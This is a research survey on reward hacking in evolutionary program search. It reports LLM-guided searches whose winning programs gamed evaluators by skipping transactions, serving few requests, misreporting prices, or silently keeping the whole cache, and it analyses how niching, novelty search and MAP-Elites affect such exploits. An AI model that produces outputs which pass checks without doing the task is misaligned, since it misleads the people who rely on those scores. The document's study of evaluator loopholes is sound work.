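Strong selection makes the outcome depend more on what the search finds early. It should increase the risk from exploits that take only an edit or two, and reduce the risk from complicated ones that score higher. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploits are often simpler than the intended solutions, which suggests that simple exploits are the more common danger, but nobody has measured how often each kind occurs.

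### An audit of 600 language-model searches

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, provide some of the few systematic counts of exploits in evolutionary search. They analysed 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three search methods and five tasks. In each run, a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, wrote new programs by editing earlier ones, proposing one at each of 200 steps. The methods were OpenEvolve, with islands and a population of 40; EvoX, which evolves its own selection rule during the run; and AdaEvolve, which is adaptive.

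The researchers checked whether the winning program in each run had done the whole task. For two of the engineering tasks, they did this by running the programs again.

| Task | What the exploit did | Runs in which it won |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Left transactions out, in the extreme case 297 of 300 | 3 of 120 |
| PRISM (managing requests to a language model) | Served about 2% of the requests | 22 of 120 |
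| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | Sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreported the price of its plan | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle (a geometry problem) | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The table counts the runs in which an exploit scored highest, so it omits exploits that something else outscored. The Cloudcast figures leave out seven winning programs that the researchers couldn't rerun. In PRISM, they filtered out the exploits before comparing the three methods. Without the filter, each method's best program would have been an exploit.

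The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked the programs' output. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejected any answer that didn't place every point inside the triangle. No exploit won any of these 240 runs.

*Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper by the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), explains the scheduling loophole. The task was to order three workloads of 100 transactions each so that they finished as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + total finishing time). The evaluator checked that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained every transaction. GenProg's sorting test had almost the same flaw.

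AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99, which gave it a finishing time of 46 and therefore a score of 21,277. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended this way. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same flaw less drastically, leaving out about 45 of the 300 transactions, and scored 4,973. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, had a finishing time of 227 and scored 4,386.

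These exploits greatly affected Oved and colleagues' comparison of each evolutionary method with independent sampling, in which the model writes 8,000 programs from the task description alone. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve seemed to do 5.06 times as well as sampling, but 1.02 times as well after the researchers removed the exploits. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all its winning programs scheduled every transaction.

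The researchers also argue that earlier comparisons gave sampling too small a budget. An evolutionary search puts the parent program and part of the archive into each prompt, so each proposal uses about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an independent sample. With equal token budgets and the exploits removed, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one of these. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution was 23% to 28% ahead. Oved and colleagues call these margins lower bounds, because sampling had nearly stopped improving at the budgets they compared, while evolution was still improving.

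The size of evolution's advantage also depended on the model. When the team repeated the three engineering tasks with Google's gemini-2.5-flash, evolution beat sampling by 30% on average at equal token cost. This model produced no winning scheduling exploit, and all 118 winning programs that the team checked scheduled every transaction, but three of its Cloudcast winners misreported their price. All three winning scheduling exploits came from gpt-5-mini, which may be chance. If both models produced such exploits at the same rate, this would happen about one time in eight.

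### Selection or discovery

These runs partly test the claim that selection, more than discovery, makes gaming common. The strongest support comes from the worst transaction-scheduling run. Its top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of its candidates had that exploit's score.

The model is very unlikely to have discovered the extreme scheduling exploit 69 separate times in this run. The exploit scored more than four times as much as any honest program, so it would have won every run in which it appeared, yet exploits of any kind won only 3 of 120 runs. This means the model hardly ever found it in the other runs. Almost certainly, the search found it once or a few times in this run and kept selecting programs that contained it as parents, and the model preserved it while rewriting the code around it. Selection therefore explains most of the exploit's prevalence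 within the run.

Running a search several times and keeping the best result adds another round of selection. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 scheduling runs produced exploits, so a user who picks one of those runs at random has a 5% chance of getting an exploit. The chance rises to 15% for the best of three runs and 100% for the best of all 40. For two of the three methods, the best scheduling program from 40 runs was an exploit, although an exploit was the top program in only 2.5% of runs overall. *Evolution or Illusion?* notes that studies with one to three runs would rarely have revealed the flaw in the evaluator.

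The claim is much weaker as an explanation of how often exploits occur. The same three methods produced exploits in 18% of the PRISM runs, 2.5% of the scheduling runs and none of the mathematical ones. The methods' selection rules can't explain this difference, since all three methods were used on every task. More plausible causes are the flaws in each evaluator, how easily the model could find them, and how the scores from exploiting them compared with those of legitimate programs.

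Independent sampling could in principle separate discovery from selection, because sampled programs have no parents. Oved and colleagues don't report how many sampled programs were exploits, but EvoX's ratio was 1.04 before and after they applied the same checks to both sides. This suggests that exploits didn't set the top scores among the samples. But it doesn't show that evolution is better at discovering exploits. Evolution produced three winning runs in 24,000 proposals, or roughly one discovery per 8,000. At that rate, a pool of 8,000 independent samples would have a 37% chance of containing no exploit.

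The study also didn't vary selection pressure by itself. AdaEvolve, EvoX and OpenEvolve differ in several ways, so comparing their numbers of scheduling exploits doesn't isolate its effect. Goldberg and Deb's calculation suggests that weaker selection would have left fewer copies of the exploit in the worst run. But the run would still have returned the exploit, because it needs only one copy with the highest score to do so.

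## Fitness sharing, crowding and speciation

Niching methods try to prevent the highest-scoring candidate from taking over the population, whereas islands only delay this. They make each candidate compete mainly with similar candidates, which together form its niche. If an exploit and an honest solution belong to different niches, the search can keep both. The share of the population each one gets depends on the method.

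### Fitness sharing

John Holland introduced the idea of fitness sharing, and David Goldberg and Jon Richardson improved it in 1987. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, explain that the method lowers a candidate's score according to how many similar candidates the population contains. The shared score of candidate i is

f′(i) = f(i) / Σ sh(d(i, j))

Here f(i) is the candidate's own score and d(i, j) is its distance from candidate j. The sum runs over the whole population, including i itself. The sharing function sh is usually

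sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

The niche radius σ is the distance at which two candidates stop counting as similar, and α, normally 1, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A candidate that scores 12 and has no neighbours keeps its 12 points. If it has two exact copies, each of the three gets a shared score of 4. If it instead has one neighbour at half the niche radius, its shared score is 12/1.5, or 8.

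Distance can be genotypic, usually the number of bits in which two strings differ, or phenotypic, such as the distance between the parameter values they encode. The designer has to choose σ in advance, and Sareni and Krähenbühl consider this the method's major flaw because it requires knowing how far apart the good solutions are. If σ is too large, an exploit and an intended solution count as one niche, and the exploit outscores the intended solution. A σ that is too small splits versions of one exploit into separate niches, each with its own share of the population.

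### How sharing divides 100 places

Suppose the algorithm draws parents with probabilities proportional to their shared scores. Each niche consists of identical candidates, and the niches are too far apart to share with each other. In a niche of n candidates that each score f, every member has a shared score of f/n. The niche's total is n × f/n, which is just f. With k niches and N places, the first niche can therefore expect

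N × f1 / (f1 + f2 + … + fk)

places in the next generation, before mutation and crossover change anything. The niche's current size has dropped out, so a niche with one member can expect as many places as a niche with fifty, if their scores are equal.

The table applies this to a population of 100 with one honest niche, which scores 10, and one exploit niche.

| Exploit's score | Expected honest places | Chance that the honest niche vanishes in one generation |
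|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | practically zero |
| 100 | 9 | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Sharing works well against an exploit that scores 15, because an honest niche that starts with half of the population keeps about 40 places indefinitely. Without sharing, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions would grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation, leaving the honest niche with about 2 places after ten generations.

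If an exploit scores 1,000, each draw misses the honest niche with probability 1,000/1,010, and all 100 draws miss it with probability (1,000/1,010)^100, or 37%. This risk recurs every generation, so the honest niche has only about a 1% chance of lasting ten generations. Sharing therefore protects honest solutions least from exploits that inflate the score enormously. The overflow in the aircraft-landing simulator might have been one of these if the score had had no maximum.

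A larger population makes the honest niche less likely to vanish. With 1,000 places, the niche gets about 10 on average, and its chance of vanishing in a generation is about 1 in 21,000. The method of choosing parents also affects this risk. Sareni and Krähenbühl got their best results with stochastic universal selection, which lays the candidates along a line, gives each a length proportional to its shared score, and picks parents at evenly spaced points. With this method, a lone honest candidate that averages 0.99 places gets one place 99% of the time, which reduces the risk of losing the niche from 37% to 1%.

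Many searches also raise scores to a power before sharing them, because sharing alone distinguishes poorly between excellent and fairly good solutions. On a test function with 32 best solutions and several million inferior peaks, Sareni and Krähenbühl found that sharing without this scaling located none of the 32. They used powers of up to 15. But a power of 15 turns the otherwise harmless difference between scores of 10 and 15 into a ratio of 1 to 438, which leaves the honest niche with only 0.2 places on average.

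### Crowding

Crowding restricts which candidates a new one can replace, without changing any scores. In Kenneth De Jong's 1975 version, a new candidate replaces the genotypically most similar member of a small random sample of the population. The sample may contain nothing similar, so an exploit that has many children can still spread. For example, if 10 of 100 candidates use an exploit and the sample size is three, 73% of samples contain none of them, and the exploit's next child replaces a candidate that doesn't use it.

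Samir Mahfoud's deterministic crowding does not use the sample. Two parents produce two children, and the algorithm matches each child with the parent it resembles more, preferably by phenotypic distance. The child replaces that parent only if it scores higher. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes a version without crossover, which picks parents at random regardless of score and also lets a child replace its parent when their scores are equal. In this version, the population consists of separate lineages that improve independently.

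In this version, an exploit replaces only one candidate, its own parent, whether it scores 15 or a million. Its later copies can only replace the exploit itself.

The exploit can still become common if it arises independently in other lineages. Suppose every lineage has one child per generation, and each child of an honest parent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the exploit. After 1,000 generations, about 63% of lineages will have switched to the exploit, and none will switch back, because honest solutions score lower. By comparison, an exploit that spreads by copying under tournaments of two takes over a population of 100 in about nine generations. Crowding therefore greatly slows the spread of an exploit that is hard to discover, but not of one that nearly every lineage can reach in a few steps.

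Crossover weakens the separation between niches. Sareni and Krähenbühl ran deterministic crowding with 100 candidates on a function with five peaks. The search found all five peaks in the first generations, but children on the fourth peak gradually replaced candidates on the third, which was empty by generation 200. They attribute this to replacement errors at the edges of niches. In the same way, children that exploit a loophole could replace candidates in a neighbouring niche that solve the task as intended.

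### Speciation in NEAT

NEAT is a method for evolving neural networks, including their structure, which Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, built around a form of fitness sharing. Each connection in a network is a gene with a weight and an innovation number, which records when that connection first appeared in the search. By lining up these numbers, NEAT can compare networks of different shapes. The distance between two networks is

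δ = c1 × E/M + c2 × D/M + c3 × W

E is the number of excess genes, which lie beyond the range of the other network's innovation numbers, and D is the number of other unmatched genes. W is the average difference in weight between matching genes. M is the number of genes in the larger network, or 1 if both networks have fewer than 20. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set c1 and c2 to 1 and c3 to 0.4. Similarity here depends on common ancestry and similar weights, not on what the networks do.

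NEAT represents each species by a random member from the previous generation. A new network joins the first species whose representative is within a threshold distance, usually 3. If no representative is that close, the network starts a new species. NEAT then divides each network's score by the size of its species and assigns offspring to each species in proportion to the sum of these shared scores. That sum equals the species' average raw score, so if two species average 10 and 15, they get 40 and 60 of 100 offspring.

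Stanley and Miikkulainen say that any one species is unlikely to take over the population. This is true if the species have similar scores. Suppose there are five species of 20 networks, every network scores 10, and then one network finds an exploit that scores 1,000. Its species' average rises to 59.5, so the species gets 60 of the 100 places in the next generation. NEAT also removes the lowest scorers within each species, so the exploit will probably soon spread through its whole species. That species then gets 96 places, and the other four get about one each.

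Another NEAT rule stops a species from reproducing if its best score hasn't improved for 15 generations. This could remove an exploit that already earns the maximum score, since that score can't improve, but the rule also applies to species that solve the task as intended and have stopped improving.

### Weak exploits get protection too

Stanley and Miikkulainen used speciation in NEAT because a new node or connection usually lowers a network's score at first. Mutations need several generations to adjust the weights, and ordinary selection would remove the network before then. In one test, they started from networks with no hidden nodes, which can't compute the logical function XOR. NEAT added the necessary structure and solved the problem in all 100 runs, after 32 generations on average. This test doesn't isolate the contribution of speciation, but they also removed parts of the method in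 ablation studies and concluded that each part was necessary.

Fitness sharing also helps an unfinished exploit survive. Suppose 99 honest candidates score 10, and a mutant scores 6 but is one mutation away from an exploit that scores 15. In tournaments of two, the mutant wins only if the algorithm draws it twice, so it has about a 1% chance of having any child. Under fitness sharing, if the mutant is different enough to count as its own niche, it gets 6/16 of the next generation on average, or about 38 places. If one in 1,000 of the niche's children has the final mutation, the search has an even chance of finding the exploit within 19 generations.

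Speciation protects a new network only if the change is large enough to place it in a new species. Adding a node to a small network in NEAT creates two new connection genes, which puts the new network at a distance of 2 from its parent. If the threshold is 3, the network needs further differences in its genes or weights to form its own species.

Deterministic crowding wouldn't save the mutant, because a child that scores 6 loses to its parent that scores 10. It does protect a low-scoring lineage whose score never has to drop. A lineage that starts at 3 and gains a point at a time can reach the exploit at 15, even though the rest of the population scores 10. Under ordinary selection, that lineage would probably have died out early.

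These methods also help honest solutions. If the population already consists of easy exploits, sharing gives a weak but honest newcomer the same large number of places, and crowding lets an honest lineage that improves slowly survive long enough to reach its peak fitness.

### What runtime analysis has proved

Runtime analysis is the mathematical study of how long an algorithm takes to reach a goal. Sudholt surveys its results on diversity mechanisms, including those he proved in 2009 with Tobias Friedrich, Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt. Many of these results concern TwoMax, a problem in which a string of L bits scores its number of ones or zeros, whichever is larger. The string of all ones and the string of all zeros share the top score and differ in every bit. One can represent an exploit and the other the honest solution.

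The basic algorithm mutates a random parent and replaces the worst member of the population if the child scores at least as well. The table gives its chance of finding both top strings with a population of N. "Almost never" means that the probability approaches zero as the strings get longer, even over an impractically long run.

| Mechanism | Finds both top strings | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost never | N grows more slowly than L/log L |
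| No duplicate strings | Almost never | N grows more slowly than √L |
| No duplicate scores | Almost never | N is at most polynomial in L |
| Deterministic crowding | With probability at least 1 − 2^(1−N) | N is at most polynomial in L |
| Fitness sharing | Yes | N is at least 3, and distance is the difference in the number of ones |
| Clearing | Yes | N is at least L²/4, with one winner per niche |

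Clearing, a relative of sharing, keeps the full score of the best candidate in each niche and sets all other scores to zero. When a mechanism succeeds, the expected time is short, on the order of N × L × log L mutations.

The crowding result follows because the lineages are independent. Each is equally likely to end at either of the two top strings, so all N end at the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)^N. Ten lineages find both with probability 99.8%. Without a mechanism for preserving diversity, a population that is small relative to the string length converges on one of the two, and by symmetry this is the exploit half of the time. Crowding with ten lineages therefore raises the chance of finding the exploit from 50% to 99.9%, and raises the chance of finding the honest solution equally.

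The same reasoning applies to unequal hills, provided that no lineage changes hills. If 5% of lineages lead to the exploit, a population of 100 finds it with probability 99.4%, and the exploit ends up with about 5 of the 100 places regardless of its score. Crowding preserves the proportions that happened to arise in the starting population, whereas sharing sets them by score.

Sharing can also find an exploit when every candidate starts on the honest hill. According to Sudholt, the population first climbs that hill. Once enough candidates are near the top, sharing reduces their scores so much that a candidate gains by being far from them. The lowest scorer then moves back down, reaches the other hill and climbs it. Under clearing, candidates with a score of zero wander at random, so they can cross a valley. Under deterministic crowding, a population that starts high on the honest hill stays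 there unless a single mutation flips a great many bits.

These results depend on details of the algorithm. With a population of only two, fitness sharing fails more often than not. One cause is that the candidate on one hill may score much higher than the candidate on the other. If the stronger one produces a child similar to itself, sharing may not lower their scores enough to save the weaker one, and the child replaces it. Creating many children at once can also overfill a niche, which lowers the shared scores there until the niche dies out. Even the top-scoring strings can disappear this way, whether they are exploits or honest solutions.

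Another variant, probabilistic crowding, chooses between the child and the parent with probabilities proportional to their scores. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022) reports that its probability of finding both top strings is exponentially small. Near the top of a hill, neighbouring strings have nearly equal scores, so the winner is chosen almost at random and the lineage stops climbing. Exaggerating the score differences makes the method as successful as deterministic crowding.

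TwoMax is an artificial problem, and the successful versions of sharing measure distance in a way that separates its two hills perfectly. The rule against duplicate strings fails because slightly different strings on the same hill take over the population. This failure is perhaps more typical of real programs, since a thousand programs can all be worded differently and contain the same exploit.

### Four searches for a cache policy

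A language model stores data about each token of its prompt in a key-value cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to write such policies and scored them by how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed on RULER, a set of long-text tests. The model scores 95.7 with its full cache. With 88% of the cache evicted, it scores 84.5 under the best legitimate family of policies, which combines three measures of how much attention a token receives. The researchers found this family only after redesigning the starting program themselves.

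They then ran OpenEvolve for 500 steps per run to test whether a more diverse search could reach the family from an older starting program. OpenEvolve's diversity mechanisms are islands and MAP-Elites cells, so these runs don't test sharing or crowding directly. Temperature controls how random the language model's edits are.

| Islands | Population | Temperature | Score as first reported | Score after correction |
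|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The two scores of 95.6 came from the same exploit. The original code sorted the tokens so that the k most important came last, then kept only the last k. The evolved code had lost the five characters that selected those k tokens, so it returned every token. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens a policy kept. When the researchers put the five characters back, the scores fell by 27.4 and 68.6 points, to 68.2 and 27.0. Once the program kept every token, the rest of its code had no effect on the score, so selection could no longer improve that code. This may be why one of the corrected scores is so low.

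We can't tell from these runs whether diversity made the exploit more likely. The run with 12 islands also had a larger population, a different temperature and more frequent migration. The three runs with 9 islands differ only in temperature, but each temperature was run only once, and all four runs used the same random seed. Two exploits in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 93%. An earlier run with three islands and a population of 200 had no reported exploit, but a single run would miss the exploit half the time if the rate were 50% at every setting. Detecting a rise from 25% to 50% with reasonable reliability would take about 58 runs at each setting.

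The runs show that twelve islands and 600 programs aren't enough to keep this exploit out. They also suggest that distance from the starting program mattered more than diversity. The exploit was one small deletion away, and two runs found it. The honest family required three signals that the starting code didn't use, and no program in the 2,000 steps used any of them. After the researchers rewrote the starting program to name these signals, a single run of 500 steps scored 90.1 with 83% of the cache removed, compared with about 91.2 for the honest family. Poudel and colleagues think that a stronger language model might reach the honest family from the original starting program.

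A longer run, with 12 islands and 1,500 steps, did reach the honest family. At step 1,073, its best program used all three signals and scored 90.7 on the search's own test. By step 1,264, the best program was one from another lineage that had lost the same five characters and scored 95.6, and the search didn't retain the honest program. OpenEvolve compared programs by their length and by a numerical summary of their code, and five missing characters barely change either. An exploit of this kind can therefore be assigned the same place as the honest program it came from, and replace it by scoring higher. Deterministic crowding would have the same result, since the exploit closely resembles its parent and scores higher.

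## Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms

Fitness sharing, crowding and speciation still favour high scores, at least among similar candidates. Novelty search ignores the score when picking parents and instead favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) as a way around deceptive fitness functions. They argue that a score often doesn't reward the intermediate steps that lead to the goal, which they call stepping stones. A search that keeps collecting new behaviours has a good chance of collecting those steps too.

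### How novelty search works

The designer chooses a behaviour characterization, which is a list of measurements of what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, it could be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stops. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to the k candidates that behave most like it:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ1) + … + dist(x, μk))

Here μ1 is the nearest candidate, μ2 the second nearest, and so on. If k is 3 and the three nearest robots stopped 2, 3 and 7 units away, the novelty is 4. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15.

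The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were very novel when the search produced them. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Compute its novelty against the population and the archive.
3. Add it to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Pick parents by novelty, as an ordinary algorithm would by score, and make children from them.

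The archive discourages the search from returning to earlier behaviours. In the 2008 version, the novelty threshold for entering the archive fell by 5% if 2,500 evaluations added no candidates, and rose by 20% if they added more than four. A separate test checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, because novelty does not indicate when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley argue that the search won't wander forever through endless ways to be different, because many different programs produce the same behaviour, and physics and walls limit what a robot can do. The simple behaviours also run out. Once the search has collected several ways of driving into a wall, a robot has to avoid the wall to count as new.

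### Local competition and MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms use the score again, but only to compare similar candidates. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed one that finds each candidate's k nearest neighbours, as novelty search does, and also counts how many of them have a lower score. That count is the candidate's local competition score. The algorithm treats novelty and local competition as separate objectives. One candidate beats another outright only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one.

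MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is simpler and now more widely used. The designer divides the range of behaviours into cells. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) gives the procedure:

1. Create some random candidates and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
2. Pick a candidate from the archive, change it, and evaluate the result.
3. Put the new candidate in its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant, called the elite. Otherwise discard it.
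4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In the standard version, as *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes it, every elite is equally likely to become a parent, so a high score helps a candidate win its cell but has no effect after that. *DEI* (2026) applies the method outside robotics, to small programs that fight each other in a simulated computer memory. Its cells are based on the programs' length, their lifespan and how much of the memory they touch.

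### One exploit on a small grid

Suppose a designer evolves walking robots, scores them by distance, and describes each one by its height and mass. The search has found seven honest robots, with these scores:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Middling | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Tall | empty | 2 | empty |

A mutation now produces a robot that scores 100 by using a simulator glitch to throw itself forward. The table compares two possible bodies for this robot, with k = 3 and neighbouring cells one unit apart.

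| Method | The exploit is tall and light | The exploit has the same body as the robot that scores 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by score | Beats every other robot | Beats every other robot |
| Novelty search | Novelty of 1.14, as for any robot with that body | Both robots have a novelty of 0.67 |
| Local competition | Outscores 3 of 3 neighbours | Outscores 3 of 3, while the honest robot outscores 2 of 3 |
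| MAP-Elites | Fills an empty cell, and all seven honest robots stay | Replaces the honest robot |

Under novelty search, a tall, light robot that never moved would have the same novelty as the exploit. An exploit also can't take over this kind of search by being copied, because its novelty falls as copies accumulate. Each copy has a novelty of 0.67 when the population contains two, 0.33 when it contains three, and zero when it contains four, because its three nearest neighbours are then all copies.

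Local competition caps the exploit's advantage because a robot can outscore at most its three neighbours. The robot that scored 8 without an exploit had already done so before the exploit appeared. If the exploit is tall and light, it reduces the number of neighbours outscored only for robots with similar bodies. For example, the light robot of medium height used to outscore two of its three neighbours and now outscores one. The short, heavy robot isn't affected.

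MAP-Elites gives the tall, light exploit a one-in-eight chance of being the next parent, the same as each honest robot. But its children may inherit the glitch and have different bodies. A child of medium height that scores 100 replaces the honest robot that scored 6, and its own children can take the cells around it. If the glitch works with every body shape, exploits can end up in all nine cells. Like local competition, MAP-Elites keeps an exploit from spreading only if the exploit depends on one kind of behaviour.

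### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots that had to drive through a maze in a limited time. A neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. NEAT evolved the networks in populations of 250, for up to 250,000 evaluations per run. Fitness-based search scored each robot as 300 minus its final distance from the goal. Novelty search characterized each robot's behaviour by its final position, so both methods used the same information.

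The experiment used two mazes, both with dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the harder one, a search has to pass through much lower scores to reach the goal. Each method had 40 runs per maze, and a third version of NEAT selected parents at random as a control.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by score | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
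| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for selection by score. In the hard maze, selection by score was no more useful than random selection. The final positions from a typical score-driven run clustered around the dead ends, while those from novelty search covered the maze more evenly.

NEAT already uses a niching method, fitness sharing within species, to protect diversity, but 37 of the 40 score-driven runs still failed in the hard maze. NEAT groups networks into species by their genes, and robots with very different networks can all drive into the same dead end.

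The mazes were built to be deceptive, so the results don't show how often novelty search would win on ordinary problems. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

### The two-legged robot

That paper repeats the maze results and adds a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot has 15 seconds to travel as far as it can. The robot has six joint movements to control and no sense of balance, only a contact sensor in each foot. The trial ends early if the robot falls. The score is the square of the distance between the robot's starting and final positions. The behaviour characterization is the robot's position at every second. If the robot falls, its position at that moment fills the remaining seconds.

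| | Selection by score | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 50 |
| Average distance of each run's best robot | 2.88 m | 4.04 m |
| Standard deviation | 1.04 m | 2.57 m |
| Best robot in any run | 6.8 m | 13.7 m |

Only three of the 50 score-driven runs produced a robot that travelled more than four metres. More than 40% of the score-driven runs converged on movements with fewer than four steps, which Lehman and Stanley regard as local optima, while 80% of the novelty search runs found a repeating gait. Novelty search's results varied more, as measured by standard deviation.

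### Falling forward as an exploit

Lehman and Stanley attribute the poor results of the score-driven search to its rewarding robots that fall as far forward as possible. Early robots all fall over, and the one that falls furthest gets the best score. A robot that begins to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner and score lower, in which case selection removes it, even though walking needs that rhythm. They call this falling strategy a deceptive local optimum. They don't report how many runs ended in a fall or a lunge. Each leg has two segments of 33 centimetres, so toppling alone would probably carry a robot about a metre at most, and the average distance of 2.88 metres suggests that many of the final robots did more than topple.

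A long lunge can reasonably be called an exploit because it scores well through a flaw in the score. The designer wants a robot that walks, but the score also counts distance covered while falling, so a robot that lunges two metres without walking scores the same as one that walks two metres.

One argument against calling the lunge a loophole is that distance was the stated objective and the robot really did travel two metres. The lunge also scored far below a walking robot, which covered 13.7 metres, so a search that found the highest possible score would return a walker unless the simulator had some worse flaw. By contrast, an empty list got full marks on GenProg's sorting tests, so a program that actually sorted the list could not outscore it.

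Both descriptions of the robot seem right to me, and the useful distinction is whether a legitimate solution scores higher. The lunge is an exploit if the goal is walking, but it does harm only when the search gets stuck on it.

This limits what the experiment shows about gaming. Dropping the score helps against exploits that block the way to a better honest solution, because each robot becomes less novel as more robots lunge in the same way. It doesn't help in the same way against exploits that outscore every honest solution. If a physics bug had thrown one robot 50 metres, novelty search would have ignored its score, but a designer who then picked the robot that travelled farthest would have chosen it. In this experiment the search would also have favoured that robot, because the behaviour characterization recorded position and the nearest walker would have been more than 36 metres away.

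### Virtual creatures and the easiest body

In the virtual-creature study, Lehman and Stanley evolved bodies as well as controllers. They used Peter Krčah's recreation of Karl Sims's evolved creatures, which consist of jointed blocks and move in simulated physics. The score was the distance a creature travelled. Lehman and Stanley write that selection in such worlds tends to converge on the body that is "easiest to exploit", meaning the one that evolution can most easily make fast. This may not involve a loophole. But they add that the winning body can be an accident of the simulator, since one physics engine may favour four legs and another crawling like a worm.

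The study compared four setups, each with 15 runs of 500 generations and a population of 1,000. Novelty meant having an unusual body, measured by height, mass and number of active joints. All four setups also rewarded genetic variety.

Lehman and Stanley used three measures. The first was the highest score in the run. The second was coverage, for which they added up the distances from each point on a grid of possible bodies to the nearest creature in the final population. The third was performance within body types. They divided the possible bodies into bins and compared the best score in each bin with the best that any run had achieved there, using logarithms because some bodies are far faster than others.

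| Setup | Highest score | Coverage of body types | Performance within body types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Middle | Worst | Below local competition |
| Novelty alone | Worst | Joint best | Below local competition |
| Novelty and score, all creatures competing | Best | Middle | Below local competition |
| Novelty and local competition | Middle | Joint best | Best |

Typical runs that selected for score alone converged on one body plan, as did those that combined novelty with competition among all creatures. Krčah's system already had a form of speciation, but in preliminary tests it usually failed to prevent this convergence. Selecting for novelty alone produced many different bodies, none of which could move properly. A typical run with local competition kept worm-like crawlers, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers in the same population.

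Lehman and Stanley didn't look for exploits, so they didn't measure how often any setup produced them. Their results do support the prediction that if a simulator bug helps only one kind of body, selection by score will probably fill the population with that body, while local competition will keep others that a designer can use instead. Local competition reached a lower top score than novelty with open competition, but the top score matters less to a designer who suspects that an exploit produced it.

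### Where novelty alone falls short

Novelty search needs a space of behaviours small enough to explore. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Any robot that stopped somewhere new outside counted as novel, even if it had learned nothing about the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by score solved it in 2 of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

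The number of measurements matters less than one might expect. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial, which gave 400 numbers, and novelty search did about as well as before. They suggest this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which produce simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, tested novelty search on a task with a much larger space of solutions, where selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting by score. They therefore also examined novelty as a way to maintain diversity in a score-driven search. Gomes (2013), working on swarms of robots, notes that novelty search can spend much of its time on behaviours that are new but do not help solve the task, and that researchers have proposed several ways of combining novelty with the score.

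Combining novelty with the score can also give more refined results, because novelty search alone does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the combination found more exact ones. A combination also achieved the highest score in the virtual-creature study.

Designers worried about gaming face a trade-off. The large, open-ended problems where novelty search alone does poorly are also the ones where it is hardest to write a score without loopholes, and adding the score back again rewards solutions that exploit them.

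### Proofs that quality-diversity can help

In experiments, quality-diversity algorithms had often found a better solution than algorithms that search only for the single best one. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, proved that this can happen. They compared MAP-Elites with a standard algorithm that keeps a fixed number of candidates, adds one child at a time and drops the worst candidate.

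MAP-Elites comes about as close to the best solution as any fast algorithm can guarantee on two kinds of problem that have no known fast exact method. One is choosing a limited number of items when adding an item never hurts but brings roughly diminishing returns. The other is set cover, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every required element. On some instances of these problems, the standard algorithm's expected running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

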